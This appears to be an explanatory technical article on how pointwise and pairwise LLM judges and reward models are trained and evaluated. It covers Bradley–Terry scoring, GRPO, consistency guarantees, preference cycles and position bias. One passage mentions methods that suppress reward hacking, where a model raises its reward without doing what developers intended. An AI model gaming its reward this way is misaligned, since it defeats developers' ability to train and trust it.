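# Pointwise and pairwise reward models: consistency, training from preference pairs, and accuracy

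## Judges that score one answer and judges that compare two

Developers of language models often need to know which of several answers to a prompt is best. Asking people is slow and expensive, so developers give much of this work to other language models. A judge is a model that evaluates another model's answers. Developers usually call it a reward model when they use its output to train a model or select answers. A pointwise judge takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score. A pairwise judge takes a prompt and two answers and returns which is better, sometimes with a score for each.

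*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a school problem that asks for the height of a rectangular prism with a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base area of 16 square decimetres. Answer 1 solves 96 = 16 × h and correctly gets 6. Answer 2 sets up the same division but gets 5. A pointwise judge scores each answer in a separate run, given the prompt but not the other answer. In the illustration, it gives Answer 1 a score of 5 and Answer 2 a score of 1, and the preference for Answer 1 appears only when someone compares the two scores. A pairwise judge receives the prompt and both answers together. In the illustration, it outputs that Answer 1 gives a complete solution, that Answer 2 contains a calculation error, and that Answer 1 is better.

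A pointwise judge needs ten runs to score ten answers, while a pairwise judge that compares every answer with every other needs 45. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted this drawback of pairwise judging in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which described both ways of prompting a language model to act as a judge. They also suspected that a pointwise judge would miss subtle differences between two answers, and that its scores would drift if the judge model changed. A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first (position bias).

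Zheng and colleagues wanted judges for ranking chat assistants, and found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a judge can also pick the best of several sampled answers before the user sees any of them (best-of-n), or supply the reward in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds the filtering of training data. Best-of-n requires only the top answer, but reinforcement learning normally requires a number for every answer, so a verdict of "A is better" must first be converted into one.

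### Input, labels and output

"Pointwise" and "pairwise" describe the judge's input. People often use the same words for the labels the judge was trained on or the form of its output, which causes confusion because a developer can choose each of the three separately.

Labels come as ratings or as preference pairs. A rating is a number that a human or machine annotator gives to a single answer. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled better (the chosen answer) and one labelled worse (the rejected answer). Whether a judge is pointwise or pairwise doesn't determine which kind of label it must learn from. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used ratings from an AI annotator to train its reward model to rank one answer above another, with the gap between the two ratings as a margin in the loss. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) trained reward models from one base model, Alpaca-7B, on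 ratings and on rankings, then used them for the same best-of-n selection. Pairs are more plentiful, and Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *IRPM* that ratings of individual answers cost more to collect at scale.

A scalar reward model outputs a single number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RewardBench* that developers typically build one by taking a language model and either adding a linear layer that outputs one value or replacing the final word-predicting layers with such a layer. A generative judge keeps its word-predicting layers and writes out its reasoning, followed by a score or a verdict.

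Input and output really are independent. Ye and colleagues describe a scalar model that takes both answers at once and returns a single number for the pair, so a bare number does not make a judge pointwise. Neither does a score per answer. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained one judge that reads two answers together, reasons about them and writes a score for each. That judge is pairwise, since either score may change if the other answer changes. (Some judges read a whole list of answers, and the same caution applies to their scores.)

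### Scores from comparisons: the Bradley–Terry model

Learning scores from comparisons is much older than judges that reason in text. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched two short clips of behaviour and marked the one they preferred, and the researchers fitted a reward function to those choices. The paper compares this method to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players gives an estimate of who will win.

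OpenAI's researchers extended the idea to general instruction following in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their reward model took a prompt and one response and output one number, so it was pointwise in use, but they trained it on rankings. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. Because the model scored each response separately, nine responses needed nine passes through the network rather than 36. The researchers then used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

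What connects the comparisons to the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. Then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

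where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the model so that the labels it was given become as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all pairs,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

In the prism example, with scores of 5 and 1, the difference is 4. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers Answer 1 is therefore σ(4) ≈ 0.98. The loss is about 0.02, so training on this pair would change the model little.

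On harder pairs, the two scores can be nearly equal or in the wrong order. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran an existing reward model on three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A correct one, which named quantum superposition, received 4.48. A copy made wrong by changing "superposition" to "entanglement" received 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer received 4.66. If one treats these as Bradley–Terry scores, the correct answer beats its near-copy with probability 0.502, for a loss of 0.69, and beats the longer wrong answer with probability 0.455, for a loss of 0.79. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size $1-P$, which determines how strongly each pair would push its two scores apart in training. It is 0.02 for the prism pair and about 0.50 and 0.55 for the two cat pairs. The loss therefore has the most effect on pairs that the model gets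 wrong or can barely separate, and it doesn't require anyone to specify the right score for an answer.

### Judges that write before they score

The scalar model gives no reasons for its scores, and Ye and colleagues point out that it readily picks up accidental patterns in the preference data, such as a preference for long answers. It also can't reason for longer on a hard case, as a generative judge can. In one example from Whitehouse and colleagues, a pairwise judge compares two solutions to a problem about sums over the two-element subsets of {1, …, 6}. It first works out the total itself, 105, then checks both solutions against that figure and finds the addition error in the second.

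Their pointwise judge has no second solution to look at. To make up for this, they tell it in the prompt that it will see several responses to the same question, one at a time, and must evaluate each independently. They ask it to describe an ideal response, write a concrete example if possible, and compare the actual response with that. The judge then gives a score from 0 to 10, with at most one decimal place. This allows 101 possible scores, so two answers of different quality can easily tie.

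Prompting a model to grade single answers goes back at least to Zheng and colleagues. Training such a judge was harder, and according to Song and colleagues it typically relied on ratings. The Bradley–Terry loss does not transfer directly, because a scalar model's score varies smoothly with the network's parameters and training can adjust it up or down, while a generative judge's score is sampled text that may differ from one run to the next. Whitehouse and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, rewarding the judge when its separate scores for the two answers matched the order of the preference label. This is distant supervision, since the label constrains each score only indirectly. They count training a reasoning pointwise judge from pairs alone among their novel contributions. That seems fair if the claim is limited to reasoning judges, since scalar models had long been trained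 from pairs alone. Song and colleagues later extended the Bradley–Terry model to sampled scores, and they describe another system, PaTaRM, as concurrent work on the same problem.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Both J1 and IRPM rely on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the model under training produces a group of $G$ outputs, called rollouts (DeepSeek used 64). Each rollout $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and the method turns this into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

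$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The update makes every token of an above-average rollout more likely and every token of a below-average one less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. PPO, an older method, gets its baseline from a second network that is usually about as large as the model and must be trained alongside it. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often sample far more outputs per prompt to make GRPO work.

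Rewards are often either 1 or 0. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, gives a rollout 1 if a program finds its final answer equivalent to the correct one. If one rollout in a group of four is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. This is a problem for any judge that often gives equal scores.

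Developers can use GRPO to train a judge or to train an ordinary model with a judge's help. When they train a judge, each rollout is a written judgement, and the reward depends on whether it agrees with the preference label. When they train an ordinary model, each rollout is an answer to a user's prompt, and the judge supplies the reward.

### The benchmarks

The experiments on these judges repeatedly use five test sets. The number of answers per prompt varies between them, and so does the score expected from random guessing.

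- RewardBench tests whether a judge prefers a verified better answer in ordinary chat, trickier chat, safety and reasoning, with two answers per prompt.
- RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. Of these, 1,763 test factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and keeping to the question, with one right and three wrong answers each, so that guessing yields 25%; the other 102, a part called Ties, are questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.
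- RM-Bench tests sensitivity to small errors and resistance to style, with six answers per prompt: a right and a wrong one, each in a concise, a detailed and a formatted version, which makes nine comparisons.
- JudgeBench consists of 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with one correct and one subtly wrong answer from the same model, and Tan and colleagues run each pair in both orders.
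- PPE Correctness, which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tests whether a judge can tell right from wrong among 32 answers that one model gave to the same prompt, with five right–wrong pairs per prompt for the accuracy figure.

A pointwise judge can take all of these tests by scoring each answer separately, and it gets a pair right if the better answer scores higher. Comparing published scores still takes some care. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested generative judges both by having them pick the best of four answers and by having them rate each answer alone. They reported the better result for each model, so the score alone doesn't show which method produced it.

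All five benchmarks also check the order of scores, not the scores themselves. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) separates such pairwise benchmarks from single-rating ones, such as FLASK and BiGGen Bench, which supply human or GPT-4 ratings of individual answers. The distinction matters because a pointwise judge that gave 9.1 to every right answer and 9.0 to every wrong one would get full marks on all five, although its scores would be nearly useless for judging whether an individual answer was good.

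## What scoring each answer separately guarantees

Whitehouse and colleagues call pointwise judges "inherently consistent", whereas a pairwise judge's verdict can change when the order of the two answers is switched. A short argument about numbers is enough to establish the claim about pointwise judges and to identify when it fails.

Suppose a judge assigns the score $s(x,a)$ to answer $a$ for prompt $x$, where $s$ is a fixed function, so the same prompt and answer always get the same score. We then prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ exactly when $s(x,a) > s(x,b)$.

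The judge computes $s(x,a)$ without using $b$, and $s(x,b)$ without using $a$, so the order of the answers cannot affect the verdict. If the scores are 7 and 5, the answer with 7 wins whichever answer is listed first.

The verdicts also cannot form a cycle. If $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, then $s(x,a) > s(x,b) > s(x,c)$, so $a$ beats $c$, a property called transitivity. A longer cycle, in which $a_1$ beats $a_2$, $a_2$ beats $a_3$ and so on until the last answer beats $a_1$, would require $s(x,a_1)$ to be greater than itself. Ties are transitive too, so if $a$ ties with $b$ and $b$ ties with $c$, then $a$ ties with $c$. The scores therefore always rank the answers, although several answers may share a place.

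Finally, adding or removing a candidate $c$ doesn't change the score of $a$ or $b$, because the judge scores each of them without $c$ in its input. In best-of-n selection, a new answer can replace $a$ as the winner, but it can't make $b$ win instead. In GRPO, the size of an answer's advantage depends on the rest of the group, but the advantages keep the same order as the scores.

None of this applies to the J1 judge that scores two answers together. It could score $a$ above $b$, $b$ above $c$ and $c$ above $a$, because each answer gets a new score in each comparison.

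Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove the converse, that if the majority preferences among a set of answers contain no cycle, some score reproduces them. Scores can therefore represent a set of preferences if and only if it has no cycle. When there are no tied votes, one can build such a score by hand. At least one answer must be unbeaten, because otherwise one could keep stepping from each answer to one that beats it, and in a finite set these steps would eventually return to an earlier answer and close a cycle. The unbeaten answer gets the top score, and one repeats the step with the remaining answers to assign the lower scores.

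The Bradley–Terry model requires more than a consistent order, because its scores must also match the preference probabilities. If people prefer $a$ to $b$ 90% of the time and $b$ to $c$ 90% of the time, the model implies that they prefer $a$ to $c$ 98.8% of the time. If the true figure were 70%, there would be no cycle, so a score could still rank the three answers correctly, but no Bradley–Terry scores would match all three percentages.

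### A consistent judge can be wrong

Suppose a judge scores each answer by its length, so that $s(x,a)$ is the number of words in $a$. It passes every test above, because its verdicts never change with order, never form a cycle and never depend on other candidates. But it always scores a longer wrong answer above a shorter right one. A judge that gives every answer a 5 is also consistent, but its scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

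Real reward models make less extreme errors of the same kind. For example, the model that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested on Schrödinger's cat scored a long wrong explanation above the correct one. Swapping the two answers would not reveal the mistake, because their order doesn't affect pointwise scores. With a pairwise judge, a swap sometimes changes the verdict, which shows the developer that the verdict is unreliable.

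The proof also assumes a fixed prompt, so it doesn't show that a score of 7 on one prompt means the same as a 7 on another.

### Sampled scores can cycle

When a generative judge samples its score, $s(x,a)$ is a random variable, and the proof does not apply when each comparison uses new samples.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example based on a classic dice puzzle. The example is about three policies, but it also works for three answers with random scores. Suppose the judge gives A a score of 2, 4 or 9, B a score of 1, 6 or 8, and C a score of 3, 5 or 7, with each answer's three scores equally likely. Each pair of answers then has nine equally likely combinations of scores.

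| Comparison | Combinations in which the first answer wins | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2–1, 4–1, 9–1, 9–6, 9–8 | 5/9 |
| B against C | 6–3, 6–5, 8–3, 8–5, 8–7 | 5/9 |
| C against A | 3–2, 5–2, 5–4, 7–2, 7–4 | 5/9 |

So A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. If one draws new scores for each of the three comparisons, the results form a cycle about 26% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from three fair coin flips. Repetition makes a cycle more likely, and if one repeats each comparison many times, the majority verdicts will almost certainly form one.

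Averaging the scores has the opposite effect. All three means are 5, so the cycle disappears and leaves a three-way tie. The mean works because it is one fixed number per answer, which is all the proof needs. Any other fixed summary would work too, but different summaries give different rankings:

| Summary | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 2 | 1 | 3 | C, A, B |
| Middle score | 4 | 6 | 5 | B, C, A |
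| Highest score | 9 | 8 | 7 | A, B, C |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | tie |

Each of the first three rankings is perfectly transitive, and each contradicts one of the 5/9 majorities. Choosing a summary is therefore a substantive decision. A developer who worries about bad outcomes might use the lowest score, for example, and would then pick C. Drawing one score per answer and keeping it also produces a ranking, but luck then decides which one. (An average over a few samples is also subject to luck, though less so.)

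Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how often this happens with real judges in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B score answers from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability each model assigned to each score. They preferred whichever answer was more likely to win a comparison of random draws, the rule that produces the cycle above. On triplets of answers from MT-Bench, GPT-4o's scores formed a cycle in 0.6% of cases when it wrote an explanation first and 0.2% when it did not. The figures for Llama were 0.1% and zero. When the same models compared answers in pairs, the rate reached 23% for Llama under one method of combining results from the two orders of presenting the answers.

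Cycles were probably rare because the scores varied little. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on MT-Bench was about 0.3 points with an explanation and 0.9 without, compared with 2.9 for A and B in the example. But Wang and colleagues generated each explanation by always taking the most likely next word (greedy decoding), so their figures include the randomness in the final score but not the variation between explanations. Scores from a judge that samples its reasoning, such as J1, could vary more, so cycles may not be as rare.

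### Preferences that really are cyclic

The cycles described so far were faults in the judge. People's actual preferences can also be cyclic, in which case no score can represent them.

Munos and colleagues use the same nine numbers to show that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is transitive. Suppose three people score answers A, B and C. The first gives them 2, 1 and 3, the second gives them 4, 6 and 5, and the third gives them 9, 8 and 7. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Any assignment of one score to each answer must contradict at least one of these majority preferences or treat it as a tie.

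It is less clear whether individuals also have cyclic preferences. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) lists studies from 1969 onwards that report such preferences, but notes that researchers dispute how common they are.

Liu, Long and colleagues argue that cycles are nearly unavoidable in group preferences. They assume at least three labellers, who each rank all $n$ answers by picking a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is proportional to its hidden utility $u$. The chance of at least one cycle in the majority votes approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. They conclude that no reward model can fully capture human preferences.

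The theorem shows that small panels produce cyclic data, not that the underlying preferences are cyclic. Under the assumed labelling process, the chance that a labeller ranks $a$ above $b$ is $u_a/(u_a+u_b)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\log u$ as the score. If the utilities all differ, a large enough panel would therefore vote without any cycles. The cycles come from having few labellers and many answers. The three-person example is better evidence that a score can miss a real feature of people's preferences, because its cycle would persist if each person stood for a third of the population.

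#### Models that can represent cycles

An ordinary pairwise judge can represent a cycle, but it needs a comparison for every pair of answers, and its verdicts may depend on order. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model. It reads each answer separately, as a pointwise judge does, but outputs a vector instead of a single number. In the smallest version, answer $i$ gets two numbers, $p_i$ and $q_i$, and the preference for $i$ over $j$ is

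$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(p_i q_j - q_i p_j).$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign inside the brackets, so a 70% preference for $i$ becomes a 30% preference for $j$, and the model still prefers the same answer. If $q$ is 1 for every answer, the expression reduces to $p_i - p_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. But the model can also space three answers evenly around a circle of radius 1. Each answer then beats the next with probability 0.70, and the last beats the first with the same probability. The full model uses several such pairs of numbers and weights them according to the prompt.

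If a model processes each answer separately and a symmetric rule compares the results, the verdict on two answers doesn't depend on their order or on the other candidates. For verdicts to be transitive as well, the rule must compare a single number per answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on four datasets with deliberate cycles, which they built from UltraFeedback. In one, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness and helpfulness beats honesty. The general preference model predicted 100% of the preferences, against 50% to 63% for a Bradley–Terry model. Scoring each answer separately can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the best that any score could do, although Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry results as similar to random guessing. The test used new pairings from the training dataset,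 so it measures what the model can represent more than how well it generalises.

The general preference model also did better on RewardBench, by 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter base model and 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench has only two answers per prompt, so cycles can't occur within a prompt, and the improvement must have another cause. Perhaps the extra numbers make the model easier to fit. After three rounds of training, language models trained with the general preference model won more comparisons against GPT-4-turbo's answers than those trained with Bradley–Terry scores in all four settings, but they also wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length they did worse in all four.

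#### Does training need an order?

One counterargument is that a developer eventually needs to rank the answers anyway, whether for best-of-n selection or for GRPO, and a cycle doesn't determine which answer to return or reinforce. Wang and colleagues accept that a fully general model of preferences must allow cycles, but they consider transitivity generally desirable and a sign of a more capable judge, especially when there is no curated dataset of cyclic human preferences to learn from.

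Zhang and colleagues' training method partly supports this. It samples several answers, averages each answer's preference score against the whole group, and reinforces answers with a high average. In the circular example every average is zero, so A, B and C tie, just as they did when the judge averaged its sampled scores. If only A and B are in the group, A's average is +0.43 and B's is −0.43. Adding C erases A's lead, so the numbers used for training depend on which other candidates are in the group. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise combines the model's dimensions into one aggregate for a GRPO-style update, though it adjusts their weights during training to suppress reward hacking (raising the reward without doing what the developer intended). *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead separates the transitive part of preferences from the cyclic part.

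Munos and colleagues question whether the goal should be a single best answer. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy, meaning a set of probabilities over answers, that wins at least half the time against any other policy. For the three people above, this policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. In a similar example with three types of people, a tiny change in how common each type is changes which answer scores highest, so a policy that maximises the score switches entirely from one answer to another, while the Nash policy changes only slightly. During training, the reward for each sampled answer is still a number, but that number is the chance of beating an answer from a changing opponent, so it doesn't define a fixed ranking.

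Liu, Long and colleagues prove that a Nash policy mixes several answers exactly when no single answer beats all the others by majority vote. In their model with three labellers, the chance that one answer does beat all the others falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of answers, so the policy usually mixes when $n$ is large.

Whether a judge should be able to produce preference cycles seems to depend on the prompt. If three people disagree about the best answer to a political question, a ranking hides their disagreement, while a mixed policy preserves it. In an arithmetic problem, a cycle among the answers is a mistake, so there is no harm in using a judge that cannot produce one. Most benchmarks for these judges are closer to arithmetic problems than to political questions.

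### The order of options in a rubric

A pointwise judge can't favour whichever answer comes first, but its prompt may contain other lists. Many developers supply a rubric that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, so the judge chooses from five options, as in a multiple-choice test. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of those options matters.

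The experiment used six open-weight models, two each from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families, on 2,816 items from four datasets of chat answers, stories and summaries. Each model judged every item under ten orderings of the rubric: the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of 5-4-3-2-1. Every score appeared twice in every position, so a judge that responded only to the descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time, even if it gave some scores more often than others.

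Most of the judges favored some positions over others. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first only 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. The direction of the bias depends on the model, so a developer cannot correct for it with one rule for all judges.

Despite this bias, each answer still has one fixed score and the verdicts remain transitive, as long as the rubric lists its options in the same order for every answer and the judge doesn't sample. The order of the options changes which function $s$ the judge computes, so transitivity is no longer guaranteed if one answer is scored with the options ascending and another with them descending.

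Averaging over the ten orderings cancels the judges' preference for particular positions, but it doesn't always bring their scores closer to human ones. Xu and colleagues compared this averaging with ten runs in the usual order, using six judges and the two datasets with human ratings. Correlation with the human ratings improved detectably in 8 of the 12 cases, by 0.02 to 0.08, and the other four were inconclusive. The gains were generally largest for the judges with the strongest bias. Ten random orderings did about as well as the balanced set. Three of the balanced orderings gave 70% of the improvement, while repeating the usual order ten times gave 8%.

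The effect on selection looks larger. On prompts with four candidate answers, switching from the usual order to the balanced average changed the top answer 15% to 41% of the time. Position bias probably explains only part of this, since GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. In the usual order, a judge gives each answer nearly the same whole-number score on every run, so several candidates may tie for first. Averaging over ten orderings can break those ties, which would also count as a change.

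The order of the criteria also matters in prompts that ask for several scores at once. Xu and colleagues found a significant order effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion within the list shifted its average score by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Averaging scores over different orders improved agreement with people in 6 of 12 cases.

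The most effective prompt change was including two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, which reduced the bias by about a third. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the score options left the bias almost unchanged, and writing the options as prose instead of a list increased it by about a fifth.

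## Why pairwise judges contradict themselves, and how far training helps

A pairwise judge receives a single text in which one answer comes before the other. Write $p(a,b)$ for the probability that it prefers $a$ when $a$ comes first, and $p(b,a)$ for the probability that it prefers $b$ when $b$ comes first. The order makes no difference only if

$$p(a,b) = 1 - p(b,a)$$

for every pair. Pointwise scores compared with the Bradley–Terry formula satisfy this automatically, but a pairwise judge has no such symmetry. Most language models process text from left to right, so their internal representation of the second answer can draw on the first answer, but not the other way round. The judge also has to name the winner with a label such as "A" or "B", and it may favour one label. To the network, the two orders are just two different inputs, and it has to learn that they call for the same choice.

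Asking a pairwise judge to ignore the order of the responses does not make its verdicts consistent. Whitehouse and colleagues tell their judges to avoid position bias, but their trained 8-billion-parameter judges still changed their verdicts on 29% to 37% of the pairs in PPE Correctness when the order changed.

In a toy model, a judge that favors the first answer contradicts itself when the two answers have similar scores. Suppose the judge has consistent hidden scores, with $a$ ahead of $b$ by $d$, but adds a fixed bonus $\beta$ to whichever answer comes first. Then $p(a,b)=\sigma(d+\beta)$ and $p(b,a)=\sigma(-d+\beta)$. With $\beta=0.5$ and $d=2$, the judge prefers $a$ with probability 0.92 when $a$ comes first and 0.82 when $a$ comes second, so its verdict is stable. With $d=0.3$, it prefers $a$ with probability 0.69 when $a$ comes first, but prefers $b$ with probability 0.55 when $b$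 comes first. If the judge returns the more probable answer, its verdict changes with the order whenever $d$ is smaller than $\beta$.

Real judges also flip more on difficult comparisons. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared 11 judges on three benchmarks covering safety, long-form answers and summaries, and on the harder reasoning problems of JudgeBench, and found that the judges were less consistent on harder benchmarks. The researchers took this as a sign of guessing, which is plausible because a judge that picks at random will flip on half of all pairs even without position bias.

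### Telling bias from guesswork

Researchers measure inconsistency by running the judge on each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If the judge always picks a winner, it is right in both orders on a share $C$ of the pairs, wrong in both on a share $W$, and flips on the remaining share $F$. When it flips, it is right in exactly one order, so its average accuracy over the two orders is $C + F/2$.

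Judges with the same average accuracy can contradict themselves at different rates. A judge that tosses a coin has an average accuracy of 50%, a position-consistent accuracy of 25% and a flip rate of 50%. One that always picks the first answer also has an average accuracy of 50%, but it is never right in both orders and flips on every pair.

The flip rate alone doesn't show whether a judge prefers one position. To find out, one can put the better answer first in every pair, then second in every pair, and compare the accuracies. Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) did this in *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* with models that compare two speech recordings. SpeechJudge-7B was on average 29.4 points more accurate when the better recording came second, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B favoured the first position on all five criteria they tested.

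### Rewarding the judge only when both orders are right

Whitehouse and colleagues trained several versions of their 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge to see what reduces flips. One version was trained on each pair in a single random order. Two others were trained on both orders; one received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, and the other received the reward only if both verdicts were correct. The table below shows the results on PPE Correctness, in percent. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the two columns before it.

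| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped | Right in both | Flips | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.7 | 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 25.7 |
| One random order | 58.3 | 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 25.0 |
| Both orders | 59.2 | 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 24.1 |
| Both orders, joint reward | 58.4 | 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 27.4 |

(The accuracies are up to two points higher than $C + F/2$, presumably because some outputs contain no usable verdict.)

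Training in a single order reduced flips from 44.1% to 36.7%, and showing both orders did not reduce them further. On this benchmark, the judge seems to have become more consistent because it became better at judging. On JudgeBench, however, showing both orders reduced flips from 32.9% to 27.7%, and the joint reward reduced them slightly further, to 26.0%.

Rewarding a judge separately for each order is a weak remedy because the average reward doesn't depend on the gap in accuracy between the two orders. Suppose the judge is right with probability $p_1$ in one order and $p_2$ in the other, with mean $m$ and a gap of $2g$. Separate rewards average $m$ per verdict. A joint reward, given only when both verdicts are right, averages $p_1p_2 = m^2 - g^2$ if the two verdicts are sampled independently. A judge that always picks the first answer averages 0.5 per verdict under separate rewards, the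 same as one that guesses at random. Under the joint reward it gets 0, the random guesser averages 0.25, and a perfect judge gets 1.

The joint reward made the judge more consistent without making it much better at recognising the right answer. Accuracy in the original order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%. The share of pairs on which the verdict flipped fell by 8.1 points, while the share judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.8 points and the share judged wrongly in both rose by 3.3. A developer who ran both orders and discarded every pair with a flip would keep more verdicts with the joint reward, but about 62% of the remaining verdicts would be right with either reward.

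Some position bias also seems to have remained after training. On JudgeBench, swapping the order of the answers lowered the untrained judge's accuracy from 67.4% to 42.3%. After training with the joint reward, the same swap raised accuracy from 52.3% to 64.6%, which suggests that the bias shrank and changed direction.

### Comparing the two orders within GRPO

Ordinary GRPO doesn't learn from the most biased verdicts. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer, and a developer trains it on both orders of a pair as separate prompts. Every rollout is right in one order and wrong in the other, so all rewards within each group are equal and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

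Xu and colleagues avoid this by treating the two orders as one problem, a method they call Equivalent Initial State GRPO. They sample 16 judgements in each order. Each judgement gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct, and gains or loses 0.5 depending on its format. They then calculate each judgement's advantage twice, once relative to all 32 judgements and once relative to the 16 from the same order, and add the two. Each update uses the prompt in the order that produced the judgement, because the correct label is "A" in one order and "B" in the other.

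For the judge that always picks the first answer, the comparison across all 32 judgements gives +1 to each correct verdict and −1 to each wrong one, so the judge now gets a training signal. In a milder case, the judge is right 12 times out of 16 in one order and 4 times out of 16 in the other. If every judgement is formatted correctly, a correct verdict gets an advantage of 1.58 in the easier order and 2.73 in the harder one. The method therefore reinforces correct verdicts more strongly in the order where they are rarer. Unlike J1's joint reward, it still rewards the judge for being right in only one order.

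The researchers trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs. They tested it on JudgeBench and on ReasoningJudgeBench, their own set of 1,483 pairs covering more kinds of reasoning. Results are percentages, and the flip rates are 100 minus the reported consistency.

| Training | Relative time | JudgeBench: right in both | JudgeBench: flips | ReasoningJudgeBench: right in both | ReasoningJudgeBench: flips |
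|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1 | 31.1 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| One order per pair, labels balanced | 1 | 52.0 | 26.6 | 41.3 | 24.5 |
| Both orders as separate prompts | 1 | 51.1 | 24.0 | 38.8 | 28.4 |
| Both orders as separate prompts | 2 | 51.7 | 22.3 | 42.0 | 22.1 |
| Joint comparison only | 1 | 49.1 | 30.6 | 38.0 | 31.4 |
| Joint and same-order comparisons | 1 | 56.9 | 18.9 | 45.0 | 19.5 |

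The full method beat separate prompts even when those were trained for twice as long. Joint comparison alone achieved almost nothing. The researchers suggest that correct judgements in the harder order get too little credit when they are compared with better-rewarded ones from the easier order. Their numerical example uses rewards of 1.0 and 0, which the reward rule can't produce, so this explanation is less certain than the result.

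As with J1, much of the gain came from the judge more often giving the same verdict when the responses were swapped. Average accuracy on JudgeBench, calculated as $C + F/2$, rose 1.6 points, from 64.7% before training to 66.3% after, while position-consistent accuracy rose 7.7 points. Among verdicts that stayed the same after the swap, 71% were correct before training and 70% after.

The method was also sensitive to the number of rollouts. With 16 or 24 per pair instead of 32, the flip rate on ReasoningJudgeBench was 25% and 28%, respectively, and using 64 brought no further improvement. Training on reasoning problems also lowered the judge's accuracy on HHH, a test of helpfulness and safety, from 83.3% to 77.8%.

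### More data and stronger models

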